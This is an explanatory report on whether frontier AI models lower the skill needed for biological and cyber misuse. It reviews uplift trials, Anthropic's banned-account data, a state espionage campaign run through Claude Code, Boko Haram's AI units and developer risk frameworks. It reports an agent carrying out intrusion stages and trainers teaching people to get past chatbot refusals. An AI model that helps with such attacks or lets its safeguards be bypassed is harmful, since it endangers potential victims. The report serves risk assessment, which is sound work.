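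GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. Picking out a good plan from the ten attempts takes expertise, so the model could be much more useful to an expert than to a novice, even if both typed the same request.

Research in medicine suggests that a model's knowledge doesn't always improve its users' results. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios and decided what was wrong and what to do. Models now do very well on standard medical tests, yet the people using them made no better decisions than those who relied on web searches or their own judgement. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and the models mixed good and bad recommendations. A newer model might ask for the missing details,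 but this would need to be tested with people.

Biologists disagree about how much difficulty would remain if the advice were good. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that published protocols have existed for decades and that the real obstacle is skill learned through practice and mentorship. For example, she says students sometimes attempt pipetting, the transfer of small volumes of liquid, more than 50 times before it works. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. Their paper draws on its authors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years.

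The trial partly supports both sides. About four in five novices passed the liquid-handling task, with or without a model, so pipetting at that level was not much of a barrier. Up to 41% of those with a workable plan also managed the DNA assembly. Yet hardly anyone finished the whole sequence, and Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* points out that a real weapon would take many more steps. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%, and she concludes that help with some of them leaves the odds extremely low. That is true for one person, but perfect help with three of the seven would raise the chance from 0.8% to 6.3%, an eightfold increase that would matter if many people tried.

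### The trials in order

Other trials have tested people with earlier and later models, mostly by asking them to write plans or answer questions. The two earliest, from January 2024, found little gain.

In RAND's trial, 36 people, including experts, students and novices, drafted plans for a hypothetical biological attack. People with one of two language models scored slightly lower than those with the internet alone, and people with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the result partly reflects those refusals.

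OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts who had doctorates and 50 students with some biology training. On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant. OpenAI used research versions of the model with weaker restrictions, so refusals are less likely to explain the lack of significant gains.

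Anthropic then ran a series of trials in which novices had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Claude 4 trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. One person can easily sway the average of a group this small. In a group of ten, a participant who scores 50 points above everyone else raises it by 5.

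In March 2025, the month after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that its models had helped novices somewhat, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic as saying that testers saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process with Claude Opus 4, released that May, although the model still made critical errors. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A new model can evidently give more worrying help with planning without improving at every biological task.

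For later models, Anthropic recruited people with doctorates. Those using Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction planning task as people with only the internet. Those using Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the internet group. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

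*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives different figures for Mythos Preview: 0.27 for the control group and up to 0.68 for people who used the model as an agent. The difference may be because Anthropic ran more than one exercise with this model. The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, while the ratio for Mythos Preview is 1.73 with the earlier figures and 2.52 with these. Uplift for trained scientists could therefore have fallen or risen between the two models, depending on which Mythos Preview exercise better matches the one for Opus 4.5.

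Counting serious errors allows a more direct comparison between generations. *RSP Evaluations* reports that plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, about a third fewer than the 6.6 with Opus 4.6, but a plan with four critical failures still doesn't work.

The drop could matter more than it seems, because a plan has to avoid every critical failure. If such failures struck independently and at the same average rate for everyone, the number per plan would follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a plan with none would be

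P(no critical failures) = e^−m,

where m is the average number of failures. This gives about 0.14% for m = 6.6 and 1.4% for m = 4.3, a tenfold increase. The assumption is certainly too simple, since an able person will make fewer mistakes than a weak one on every part of the plan. But it shows why a modest change in the average could go with a large change in the rare plan that works.

### Why the trials don't form a trend line

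For written plans, uplift has probably grown over this sequence, from nothing detectable in early 2024 to a clear gain in 2026. It is harder to tell how fast it has grown, because nearly everything else changed along with the models.

RAND's participants had a wide range of training, while Anthropic's early participants were novices and its later ones had doctorates. The tasks ranged from attack plans to laboratory protocols, and each had its own marking scheme. A novice will get far more credit from a grader who looks for the right general approach than from one who looks for the first fatal error. The models also differed in how readily they refused, and the internet baseline may have shifted.

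The results are also in different units, since OpenAI reported a gain in points and Anthropic reported a ratio for Opus 4.5. A ratio has less room to grow when the control group does well. A perfect score of 1 is 3.7 times a control score of 0.27, but only 2.7 times a control score of 0.37. A later trial with better-qualified participants might therefore report a smaller ratio even if the model had improved a great deal.

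The record also comes largely from one company. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison lists a human trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It evidently doesn't count OpenAI's trial of GPT-4. Meta had also said it tested novices with a Llama 4 model, but it published no figures.

A cleaner test would randomly assign similar people to use the internet, an older model or a newer one, with the same task and graders for everyone. The difference between the two model groups would be the gain from the new generation.

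### Do experts or novices gain more?

OpenAI's trial is one of the few that gave people with different levels of training the same task. The experts' accuracy improved 3.5 times as much as the students', and their completeness improved twice as much. Both estimates are too uncertain to establish that experts gain more, but it is plausible that they do, because an expert knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong, and may need help with only one or two points.

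That advantage may be narrow. In a trial that Kevin Esvelt published in 2025, biologists with graduate training answered questions about an unfamiliar kind of organism. Those with a model did slightly worse than those without one, partly because it gave them false information. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a model can mislead experts outside their own field much as it can mislead novices.

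Novices gain a great deal from models on written tests. In the on-screen trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) described earlier, novices with models outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, though they started from a very low level.

Some biosecurity researchers think trials should concentrate on people with some training. A model good enough to take a beginner through a whole project will already have helped many people who were stuck on one part of it, so developers who test only beginners will get the warning late. Past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

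Novices far outnumber experts, so they could be the larger danger even if each is less likely to succeed. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means, the expected number of attackers would be 300 among the roughly 300 million people in the United States, but only 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. The novices would be the larger danger unless they were more than 1,500 times less likely to succeed than the experts. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that powerful AI could equip a large number of malicious but otherwise average people, and that it could let experts cause destruction on a larger scale than before.

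Both arguments seem right. In Righetti's estimates, AI coaching adds 30,000 capable people with doctorates. The untrained group is so much larger that a rise of just 0.015 percentage points in the share who are capable would add as many. No practical trial could detect a rise that small. In a group of 77, one extra success raises the rate by 1.3 points. Novices matter because there are so many of them, but novice uplift could become dangerous long before a novice trial detected it. Testing people with partial training is a more practical way to get an early warning.

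Trials with experts are hard to run, and no published trial seems to have had experts do the laboratory work themselves. A researcher with three years' experience and one with twenty may both count as experts, so chance differences between small groups could hide the effect of a model. One solution is to compare each expert with themselves by having them do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order.

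### What the forecasters expected

Before the laboratory trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts for the share of novices who would finish all three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
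| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The remaining 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the other two groups.)

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, mostly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without a model. The differences between the groups are noisy, so this is weak evidence that specialists are worse at such predictions. The overall error is more informative, because people who knew how well the models did on biology tests expected them to more than double the completion rate, and the trial found no sign of such an effect.

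The results made the forecasters slightly less worried. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the model group finished and only 5% of the internet group did, they gave a median of 0.7%. So they expect laboratory uplift to matter, but not in proportion to its size. (Their definition of an outbreak includes accidents, so only part of that risk comes from misuse.)

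They also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the model group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts predate the transcript reanalysis, which gives some reason to expect faster progress. The generous calculation above reaches 11% just by correcting the choices of DNA pieces and joining method.

If the forecasters are right, repeating the trial with the same number of people would probably not detect the improvement. A trial would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 7% completion rate from 5.2%, and about 340 to distinguish 11% from 5.2%. Another result with no significant difference would therefore be little evidence about whether the newer models had helped.

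### Trials take longer than releases

Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial, says in a post for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, whereas developers usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. By the time the reanalysis of the transcripts appeared in November 2026, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) already described Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was released over a year after the trial ended.

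Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, rather than one for every release, alongside the quicker tests that developers do for each model. The trials would show whether scores on the quick tests are still a useful guide to what people can do. When models come out especially fast, researchers could run one continuous trial and recruit new participants as each model appears.

Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while he puts the cost of building two biology tests at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But dividing them among more models makes each group smaller and the trial even less able to detect small gains.

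A trial may also understate what a model will eventually let people do. Participants have only a few weeks to learn to use it well, and outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. The skill needed to misuse a model could therefore keep falling after its release, even if the model never changes.

Righetti's schedule depends on developers tightening safeguards after a release if a trial reveals a problem. They can do that with a model that runs on their own computers, and he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The schedule doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

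## What does recorded misuse show about the skill of the people behind it?

Records of misuse show what people have tried to do with models of their own accord, unlike trials, which test what volunteers can do when researchers choose the task and supply the equipment. Developers hold many of these records because they can see what their customers ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It left out accounts with too little detail to classify, so the 832 are only some of the attackers the company found.

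### What the banned accounts did

Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They counted 13,873 actions across 482 techniques. Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to write malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a breached network.

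Over the year, AI misuse shifted slightly from breaking into networks towards working inside them. Account discovery (finding which user accounts exist in a breached network) was 8.9% higher in the second six months than in the first, and phishing (tricking people into giving access) was 8.6% lower. Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), argues that work inside a network once required technical knowledge, and that AI can now do it for less skilled people.

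The researchers also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If the two halves had similar numbers of accounts, a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

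A moderate increase in scores could explain the rise, though, because the line between low and medium risk seems to run through the middle of the range, where many accounts score. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would be enough to produce it.

A high score also doesn't mean that an attack worked. The score adds its parts instead of multiplying them, so someone who develops working malware but never uses it can still get a high score. Guru and colleagues chose this method to catch such people early, which is sensible for a security team. But it means the scores can't show whether less skilled people are completing more attacks.

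### Why skill is hard to read from behaviour

Investigators have traditionally treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of skill. The median account in the study used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have pointed to a well-resourced, technically mature group five years ago. But the least skilled people in the study used about 16 on average, and the most skilled about 20. The simplest explanation is that the model supplies techniques its users never learned, so a wide range is no longer good evidence of training.

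Other traditional clues to risk were little better. The researchers' rating of each person's skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation. Whether people used the chat interface, Claude Code (as 80% did) or a direct connection to the model also made no measurable difference.

None of this shows that beginners have nearly caught up with experts. The study counted only the techniques for which people used Claude, and an expert may do much of the remaining work without it. An expert's 20 techniques could therefore be a fraction of what they can do, even if a beginner's 16 are everything the beginner can do. People who got help with a technique also may not have carried it out successfully. And the comparison has no baseline, because nobody knows how many techniques the least skilled people would have used without a model.

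Analysts infer the skill ratings from what people did, and mistakes in the ratings would make the groups look more alike. Suppose analysts sort people into two groups of equal size and misplace a quarter of each. Recorded averages of 16 and 20 would then imply true averages of 14 and 22, a gap twice as large. A beginner whose model writes polished code may also look like an expert to anyone judging by the code, so the ratings may become less reliable as models improve.

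Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues expect this marker to become less useful too as more people do such work. They think the most dangerous attackers will stand out by the software they build around a model so that the model can carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

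### What the operators already knew

The main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. A state-sponsored group used Claude Code as an agent and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, with people stepping in only at a few key points. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did.

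The group had connected Claude to existing security-testing tools and set it up to carry out the stages of an intrusion in sequence. That takes programming ability and an understanding of how intrusions work, so the operators very probably already had considerable skill. The case is good evidence that an agent can save a capable group a lot of work, but weak evidence about what a beginner could do.

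The operator's skill is harder to judge in an extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025, which targeted at least 17 organisations. The stolen data included healthcare and financial information, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. Jacob Klein, who later co-wrote the study of banned accounts, called it the most sophisticated use of agents for computer attacks he had seen. His assessment is of how well the operator used the agent, so it doesn't show what the operator could have done without it.

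Anthropic warned at the time that criminals with few or no technical skills could now conduct major operations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have weaponized its tools*. The extortion case alone can't support this broader conclusion, because an operator able to direct an agent through such a campaign might have managed a slower or smaller version unaided.

A fraud case from the same period is better evidence of a lower skill requirement. North Korean workers used Claude to help them get technology jobs at large American companies, where their wages would help fund North Korea's weapons programme. Klein said that North Korea had typically relied on people with a university education, IT experience or some English, and that the barrier to passing a technical interview was now much lower. The model seems to have replaced skills that the workers lacked. But a state was still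 organising the scheme, and passing an interview is much easier than breaking into a well-defended network.

### An armed group with its own AI specialists

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, has given an unusually detailed account of misuse outside computer crime. She interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in Nigeria, and published her findings in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes both of the movement's main factions using chatbots to get help with explosives, weapons and tactics, and to review attacks afterwards. One former fighter said they had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200.

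Most of the users had training or worked in a team. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, and each faction set up a dedicated AI unit. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts these units at five to 20 people. Their members included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, according to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they sent questions to the unit or a commander, who sent back answers.

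A misuse threshold describes one person's skill, so it is harder to apply to this arrangement. A group needs only a few people who can operate the model and judge its answers, since they can help many others who can't. The foreign trainers also taught users how to write requests and get past refusals. Safeguards therefore seem to have raised the skill needed to use the chatbots for these purposes, and the factions responded by training a few specialists.

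NDTV reported that commanders asked one of the group's AI specialists how to operate newly acquired firearms, and he told them to ask Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok seems to have taken over some of a specialist's work in this case. But the case shows little about what someone with no weapons experience could do with the same answer, because the commanders already fight for a living.

Juelich's 93-page study of Boko Haram's use of AI relies on the memories of former members. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the study had no platform records or forensic evidence linking the group to the chatbots. Former members believed that AI had made their explosives more powerful and their attacks better coordinated, but the group has been fighting for 17 years and has other ways to learn. Juelich cautions that her study can't determine whether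 AI measurably improved the group's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

Most of the reported use dates from 2024, so the study can't show what current models would add. AI companies say their safeguards have improved since then. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, argues in Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that AI is mostly a "force multiplier" for what such groups can already do, and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise says AI's effect will probably be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

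Records are even harder to interpret in biology. A developer can count the pathogen questions it blocks, but many of them are dual-use. Without knowing who asked and what they did next, nobody can tell from the count whether less skilled people are getting closer to a weapon.

### Are these just the same attackers working faster?

Sceptics think that AI mostly speeds up people who already had the skill, and Anthropic's own records give them some support. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches, analysed an 11-month version of those records covering 793 banned attackers. Fewer than 1% of them were rated as high or critical risk.

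Verizon also checked whether the attackers were using AI for unusual techniques. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs and security-testing tools, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques appeared in one or none. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect so far was to automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect.

This is good evidence that AI has not yet given attackers many new techniques, but it doesn't show whether more people can use the old ones. A beginner may be unable to operate any of those 55 programs, and a model that can do the same job would lower the skill needed without introducing a new technique. Verizon says AI is putting attacks within reach of less sophisticated people. Its technique counts aren't enough to test this claim, because they don't include what each person could do beforehand.

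Breach records can partly show whether AI's help works. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for gaining entry, yet its share of breaches in Verizon's wider data has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may be improving less experienced groups' English without making their messages succeed more often. The evidence isn't conclusive, since phishing's share would also stay flat if all kinds of breaches grew at the same rate.

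Attacks through software vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of initial break-ins, up from 20% a year earlier, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), a security practitioner's review of the report. AI may have helped attackers find or exploit the flaws. But organisations also fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those under attack, down from 38%, which could have produced much the same increase.

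Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Security vendors sell more protection when customers are alarmed, and AI developers can also benefit from publishing frightening cases. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025) observed that Anthropic's August 2025 threat report was winning the company credibility with business customers. But these interests don't always bias the findings in the same direction. Verizon also sells security services, yet played down the novelty of the attacks, and Anthropic was describing crimes committed with its own product. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's ratings against the original conversations.

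The sceptics seem to be right about the most serious cases, where the operators were already skilled or had an organisation behind them. Their case is weaker against the claim that ordinary computer crime has gradually come to need less skill. Anthropic judged many of the people whose accounts it banned to be unskilled, and they were attempting a wide range of work, but the records rarely show whether they succeeded or what they could have done without the model.

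### Could the records show the effect of a new model?

Anthropic released several models during the year covered by the study, including Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The published results aren't broken down by model, so they don't show whether these releases caused the increase in risk scores. Claude Code was also spreading during this period, and new customers were arriving. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

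In the first half of the year, there were about 0.50 accounts at medium risk or higher for every low-risk account, and in the second half there were 1.28. If the true mix of attackers hadn't changed, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones, to explain the whole increase. That seems like a lot for six months, so better detection probably isn't the whole explanation. But the rest of the increase could still come from new products or different users.

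The records also leave out everyone who avoided detection. Skilled attackers are probably better at avoiding it, and people running open-weight models on their own computers may leave no records with a developer. If Anthropic gets better at catching skilled attackers, the average skill in its records could rise even while the typical attacker becomes less skilled.

Different data would help separate the possible causes:

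| Possible cause of a change | Data that would help isolate it |
|---|---|
| A more capable model | What similar users do before and after getting the new model, with the same product and detection |
| A new product | What people do with the same model in a chat window and in a coding agent |
| Better detection | Results from running the same detection software on stored conversations from both periods |
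| More or different users | Rates per active user, and a random sample of accounts that includes ones that raised no alarm |

A staggered release would help separate a new model's effect on attempted misuse from other causes. Suppose a developer gives the model to a randomly chosen half of its customers a month before the rest. The share attempting work inside other people's networks then rises from 1.0% to 1.6% in the first group and from 1.0% to 1.3% in the second. The 0.3-point increase that both groups share could come from news, new tools or better detection. The extra 0.3 points in the first group would be the best estimate of the model's effect on attempts.

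To learn whether the model had lowered the misuse threshold, researchers would also need to know how skilled the people were beforehand and whether their attacks worked. Old code, court records or seized devices could provide evidence of earlier skill independent of conversations with the model. Victims and the firms that investigate breaches often know whether an attack succeeded, while the developer knows which model the attacker used. Estimating how often people of a given skill succeed with each model would require matching the two sets of records.

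## How do developers judge whether a new model lowers the threshold too far?

A developer has to decide before release, when there is no record of misuse to study and rarely time for a trial. The largest companies have written policies for this: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, issued a second version in April 2025, and was rewriting it in August 2026.

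These policies mostly concern the worst outcomes. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model could make fraud or routine hacking much easier and still not reach any of OpenAI's levels. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation that September.

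### Whose skill, and compared with what?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing kinds and CB-2 for new ones. The table lists them alongside three of OpenAI's levels.

| Level | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Baseline in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known threat | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
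| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model make one unaided | None |
| OpenAI Critical, computer attacks | Someone who supplies little more than a goal | Attack well-defended systems in new ways | None |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploy it | None |
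| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new weapon | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 concern much the same people, but High covers only creating the threat, while CB-1 also covers deploying it. Each extra step lowers the chance of completing the whole task, so on a literal reading a model could reach High before CB-1. The companies may not read their own wording that literally.

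Anthropic describes the CB-2 team as having millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes, but lacking one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. CB-2 therefore concerns a slight reduction in the need for a high level of skill, which a trial with novices would not detect.

OpenAI's Critical level for computer attacks describes a model that a person could misuse with almost no skill. A model reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given "only a high level desired goal", or if it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers, and develop working ways to exploit them, in many well-protected systems without human help. The person would still have to give the model suitable tools and access, which may take some skill.

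The biology level in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework refers to actors with low to medium resources. Because this describes resources rather than training, the level could cover a poor virologist but not a rich amateur. It also depends on additional expected harm, which combines the number of people who might try, their chance of success and the damage they would do. That is arguably the right quantity for deciding whether to release a model, but no trial can measure it directly. Google DeepMind also has a level for computer attacks, which Anthropic still lacks.

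The companies also differ in what sets off a new assessment. OpenAI tests any new or updated release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that its existing safeguards don't cover. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, major agents that only its staff will use, and changes such as publishing a model's weights. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. Google DeepMind sets alert scores on its tests, meant to give warning before a model reaches a capability level.

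### Five small steps

Suppose 10% of some group could complete a harmful task with the baseline tools, and each of five releases multiplies that share by 1.2. The share goes to 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7% and finally 24.9%. No release adds more than about four percentage points to the one before, but

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5.

A developer that promised to act when uplift doubled would do so at the fourth release if it compared each model with the original tools, but never if it compared each model only with its predecessor.

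The old baseline also makes the change much easier to detect. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 10% from 12%, but only about 100 in each to distinguish 10% from 24.9%. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor could therefore honestly report "no significant uplift" five times in a row while the share of capable people rose from 10% to 24.9%.

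OpenAI measures its High level in biology against a 2021 baseline, which guards against small gains adding up unnoticed, as long as someone runs the comparison. But OpenAI's framework covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains, and models derived from one below High ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase. A series of small updates could therefore add up to a large gain without any one of them triggering the framework.

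From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, so small steps counted towards the next assessment. The current policy instead relies on Risk Reports published at regular intervals. It also has a trigger for a separate analysis, but this compares a new model with those Anthropic has already analysed, including in system cards, so the baseline moves forward with each release. The Risk Reports are therefore the main protection against gradual change, because they have to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. CB-2 also has a fixed baseline. CB-1 has none, so it depends heavily on how "significantly" is interpreted.

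A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Researchers cannot give a control group the internet of 2021, so they have to estimate part of the comparison. And if a rival has already released an equally capable model, a new one may show large uplift over the 2021 baseline while adding very little danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for the risk that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic can argue that its models add little to the risk others already impose, but the report making that argument then needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company. These conditions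 are sensible, but being more protective than a very lax competitor is a weak standard. A company could keep 2021 as its baseline for measuring capability and still let its safeguards weaken.

### From quick tests to a written decision

OpenAI's framework describes an assessment in the most detail. The assessment starts with automated tests, and staff decide in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached a given level. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. If the model scores below the chosen marks, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, can conclude that it hasn't reached the level and end the assessment.

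The tests should show what a capable attacker could do with the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, at its most powerful settings and with the best available supporting software. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers should also try training the model further, as an attacker could. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

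Developers can easily fail to elicit a model's full abilities when they test it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, but the effect can be large on hard tasks. For example, a model that succeeds in 10% of single attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A test that allows only one attempt would therefore understate the model's usefulness to an attacker who can try ten times and recognise the right answer.

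If the quick tests are inconclusive, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive". This may include specialists trying to get dangerous help from the model, evaluations by outside organisations, laboratory studies and, if there is time, trials with human participants.

Staff put the test results in a Capabilities Report, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a level, has not crossed it, or needs more study. If it has crossed, a second report covers the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group only makes recommendations; OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, adds that a model now needs one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

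Anthropic's procedure depends less on fixed tests. Its first policy called for tests showing that a model was short of a dangerous level by a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company later conceded that it couldn't confidently predict that margin with its methods. Under version 3, staff write an argument about the risk, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and an appointed Responsible Scaling Officer approve or reject it. The policy doesn't detail which evaluations would show that a model has reached a dangerous level.

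An argument can include evidence that a score would miss, such as how much a model helps with the one step where novices get stuck. But an argument is also easier to shape toward a preferred conclusion, because competent people can disagree about whether it is strong, while a score that crosses a cutoff set in advance is harder to explain away.

Outside testers have no guaranteed place in either process. OpenAI will work with them "when available and feasible" if it thinks a release deserves deeper testing. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A judgement about biological weapons could therefore go through without an outside review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one. Any outside reviewers Anthropic appoints must not have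 a financial stake in the company, and it asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

### The levels that developers have declared

| Date | Model | Declared level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Safeguards for Anthropic's first weapons threshold | Could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI High, biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI High, computer attacks | Precaution |
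| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Critical, computer attacks | OpenAI believed the model met the level |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic CB-1 but not CB-2 | Judged against both thresholds |

In the first three cases, the company did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required it to argue affirmatively that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It had been able to do this for earlier models but not for Opus 4, since novices testing it had written better but still flawed plans. Anthropic therefore applied the stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold.

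In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach High. The next month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as High in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI used the same reasoning for computer attacks with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High ability in this area, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI also rated the later GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical.

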